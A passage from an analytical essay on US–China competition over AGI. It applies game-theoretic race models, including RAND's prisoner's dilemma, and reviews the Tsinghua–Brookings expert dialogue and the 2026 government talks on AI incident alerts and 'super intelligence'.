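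The result also depends on how much each state wants to lead. As long as *b* is less than *c*, the threshold is (*c* − *b*)/(*L* − *b*). If officials thought racing was more dangerous and raised *c* to 6, they would race only when *p* was above 50%. If they instead valued leading alone at 5, with *c* still at 4, they would race even if they were certain the rival would hold back.

For this reason, the belief that Washington wants lasting dominance is more dangerous than the belief that it is afraid of China. A Chinese official who thinks America's *b* is 5 should expect America to race whatever Beijing does, and so has no reason to offer mutual restraint. Many Americans think the same of China. Qi argues that neither country wants merely to preserve the present balance, and that each hopes new technology will shift it in its favor. If so, reassurance alone would not stop the race. But Qi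 is writing about military uses of AI, and armies usually want an advantage, so Qi's argument doesn't show that either country's leaders would accept a serious risk of disaster to be first to AGI.

### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, analyzes a more general version. Two countries each choose a normal pace of development or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. One of them gets AGI first, which is worth *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit, *B*, from adopting it later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, since a disaster would affect both countries.

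By accelerating, a country improves its expected prize by

*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

If *g* is greater than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. If *g* is less than *c*, they are in a coordination game, in which neither wants to accelerate alone but each will accelerate if it expects the other to. Their suspicion of each other matters only in the coordination game, where the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

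The RAND researchers do not work out how confident a country must be about its rival before it accelerates, but their payoffs imply an answer. Accelerating always brings *g*, and it adds the cost *c* only when the rival would have kept to the normal pace. It is therefore worthwhile when *g* exceeds (1 − *p*)*c*, or

*p* > 1 − *g*/*c*.

If *A* is 12, *B* is 2, *x* is 0.2 and *c* is 4, then *g* is 3 and the threshold is 25%, as in the simpler model.

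In RAND's model, both countries have the same information and the same view of the prize and the danger. This is a sensible simplification, and it shows that two governments can end up in a harmful race without misunderstanding each other. But anyone who applies the model directly to the United States and China assumes the point in dispute, that Beijing values being first the way Washington does.

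Suppose instead that American officials put *A* at 22. This raises *g* to 6, so they accelerate regardless of what China does. Chinese officials think of AI as something like electricity, which benefits late adopters almost as much as the inventor. They put *A* at 12 and *B* at 10, so *g* is only 0.6 and they will accelerate only if they are more than 85% sure that the Americans will. If they know what the Americans believe, they will be that sure and will accelerate too. An observer who saw both countries racing could easily conclude that both thought AGI would be decisive.

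Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for many rounds, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives. Restraint can then survive even when *g* is greater than *c*, provided that a country earns sufficiently more per round before AGI arrives by keeping to the normal pace than by accelerating alone. If *g* exceeds *c* by 2 and the chance of AGI in each round is 10%, an extra 0.22 per round is enough. If the chance is 50%, the country needs an extra 2. Officials who expect AGI soon will therefore think an agreement is less stable than officials who expect it later do, even if the two groups trust each other equally. As Sheehan describes them, Americans are more likely to expect it soon.

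In every version of RAND's model, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. The researchers therefore recommend ways for the two governments to share information and check each other's commitments. Checking is harder than counting missiles because most work on AGI takes place inside companies, but without it neither government could tell whether the other meant to keep its promises.

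### Fourteen rounds of unofficial talks

Chinese and American experts have been questioning each other about AI since October 2019, when Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution began an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a transcript of a public discussion, Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said that people in both capitals were talking about an arms race when trust was low and the governments rarely discussed AI. He feared that each side would misread the other's progress and that the two could drift into a conflict neither wanted.

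The participants soon found that they used the same words differently. They set up a working group on terminology and published a joint glossary in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who joined the group in 2023, recalled that everyone agreed AI's risks needed to be managed, but the question of what those risks were kept coming up. Some turned out to be familiar cybersecurity problems that AI had made worse.

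A glossary can prevent errors such as reading every Chinese program for "general" AI as an attempt to match the human mind, but it can't show what a government intends to do with the technology. Two officials could agree on a definition of AGI and still be wrong about whether the other's country was racing to build it.

The dialogue also covered how armies choose targets, whether AI weapons would comply with international law, and who should control nuclear weapons. The experts agreed that humans should make any decision to launch them. Biden and Xi endorsed that principle when they met in Peru in November 2024. The participants are proud of this, though nobody has shown that the agreement depended on their work. Both countries also gave up little by agreeing, since neither was known to want a computer to make the decision.

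Xiao said in the same discussion that the dialogue had built understanding and trust among the experts, but tension between the two countries had limited its progress. This claim is fair and modest, but the experts don't make policy, and people who have spent years in a dialogue tend to think well of it. By June 2026 the experts had held 14 rounds and produced three reports on terminology. They have not published any test of whether the American participants now predict Chinese views more accurately than colleagues who didn't take part, or whether the Chinese participants have become better at predicting American views.

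### The government talks of 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to open talks on AI between their governments. In September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met Chinese officials in Manhattan. He proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides did not discuss chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

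Trump and Xi approved a communication channel when they met in Washington later that month. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

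Chinese accounts describe the talks differently. China's Commerce Ministry had already called the Manhattan meeting the first "dialogue on AI" under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). After the summit, Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, also calls the talks an AI dialogue, and a caption describes their subject as AI's risks and benefits. Washington seems mainly to want warnings of danger, while Beijing also wants help with development, or at least fewer obstacles to it.

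The new term may itself cause confusion. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) summarizes reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen on November 19 without explaining what it meant. Participants in the unofficial dialogue had needed years to settle the meaning of much simpler terms. If American officials use "super intelligence" for a machine that could outthink humanity and Chinese officials use it for very good AI, they could agree on a text but expect quite different things from it.

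Bessent had described his plans for Shenzhen in a speech in New York the week before. According to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), he wanted a channel for reporting risks and an exchange on standards for testing models. In Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), he says the talks are also meant to prevent misunderstandings. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that, as of November 17, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

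The Shenzhen meeting produced at least one commitment broader than the nuclear principle of 2024. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is in the direction that Sun Chenghao had recommended in the Tsinghua collection. But "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to switching a system on. The dispute over chips continued (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). On November 24 Abiri's article still described the next round of the dialogue as due that month, which suggests that the leaders' conversation did not count as a round.

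### What the two sides are asking each other

In the experiment with couples, asking worked much better than imagining, but it improved predictions only on the subjects people had asked about. The government talks cover accidents, model testing and human control of weapons, and may well reduce misunderstandings about those subjects. Xiao warns that a government could mistake an AI system's failure for a deliberate attack, and a working channel would help prevent that mistake.

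Its value would depend on the evidence sent with the message. Suppose that after a cyberattack Washington sees a 40% chance that Beijing ordered it, and Beijing replies that one of its companies lost control of a model. If a guilty government would say this 80% of the time and an innocent one 90%, the reply lowers the estimate only to 37%. If Beijing also sends technical records that a guilty government could fake convincingly only 20% of the time, the estimate falls to about 11%.

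Officials have given no sign that the talks cover the beliefs that drive the race. American officials want to know whether China is trying to build AGI first, and Chinese officials want to know whether the chip controls are meant to keep China permanently behind. Keeping the controls out of the September talks probably made the talks easier to start, but it also removed the best opportunity to discuss Beijing's main evidence of American hostility.

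Officials who asked about these subjects directly would get some dishonest answers and would disbelieve some honest ones. They could learn more by asking what the other side thinks *they* are doing, since a government has less reason to hide its fears than its plans. If a Chinese official described 10 years of American policy as a single AGI program, an American would at least know which belief to correct, and could point out that Trump had revoked Biden's order.

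Before a meeting, each delegation could also write down how it expects the other to answer a list of questions, then compare its predictions with the answers. After a few rounds, both governments would know how well they understood each other's stated views, which 14 rounds of unofficial talks have not established. The exercise would not reveal whether the answers were true.
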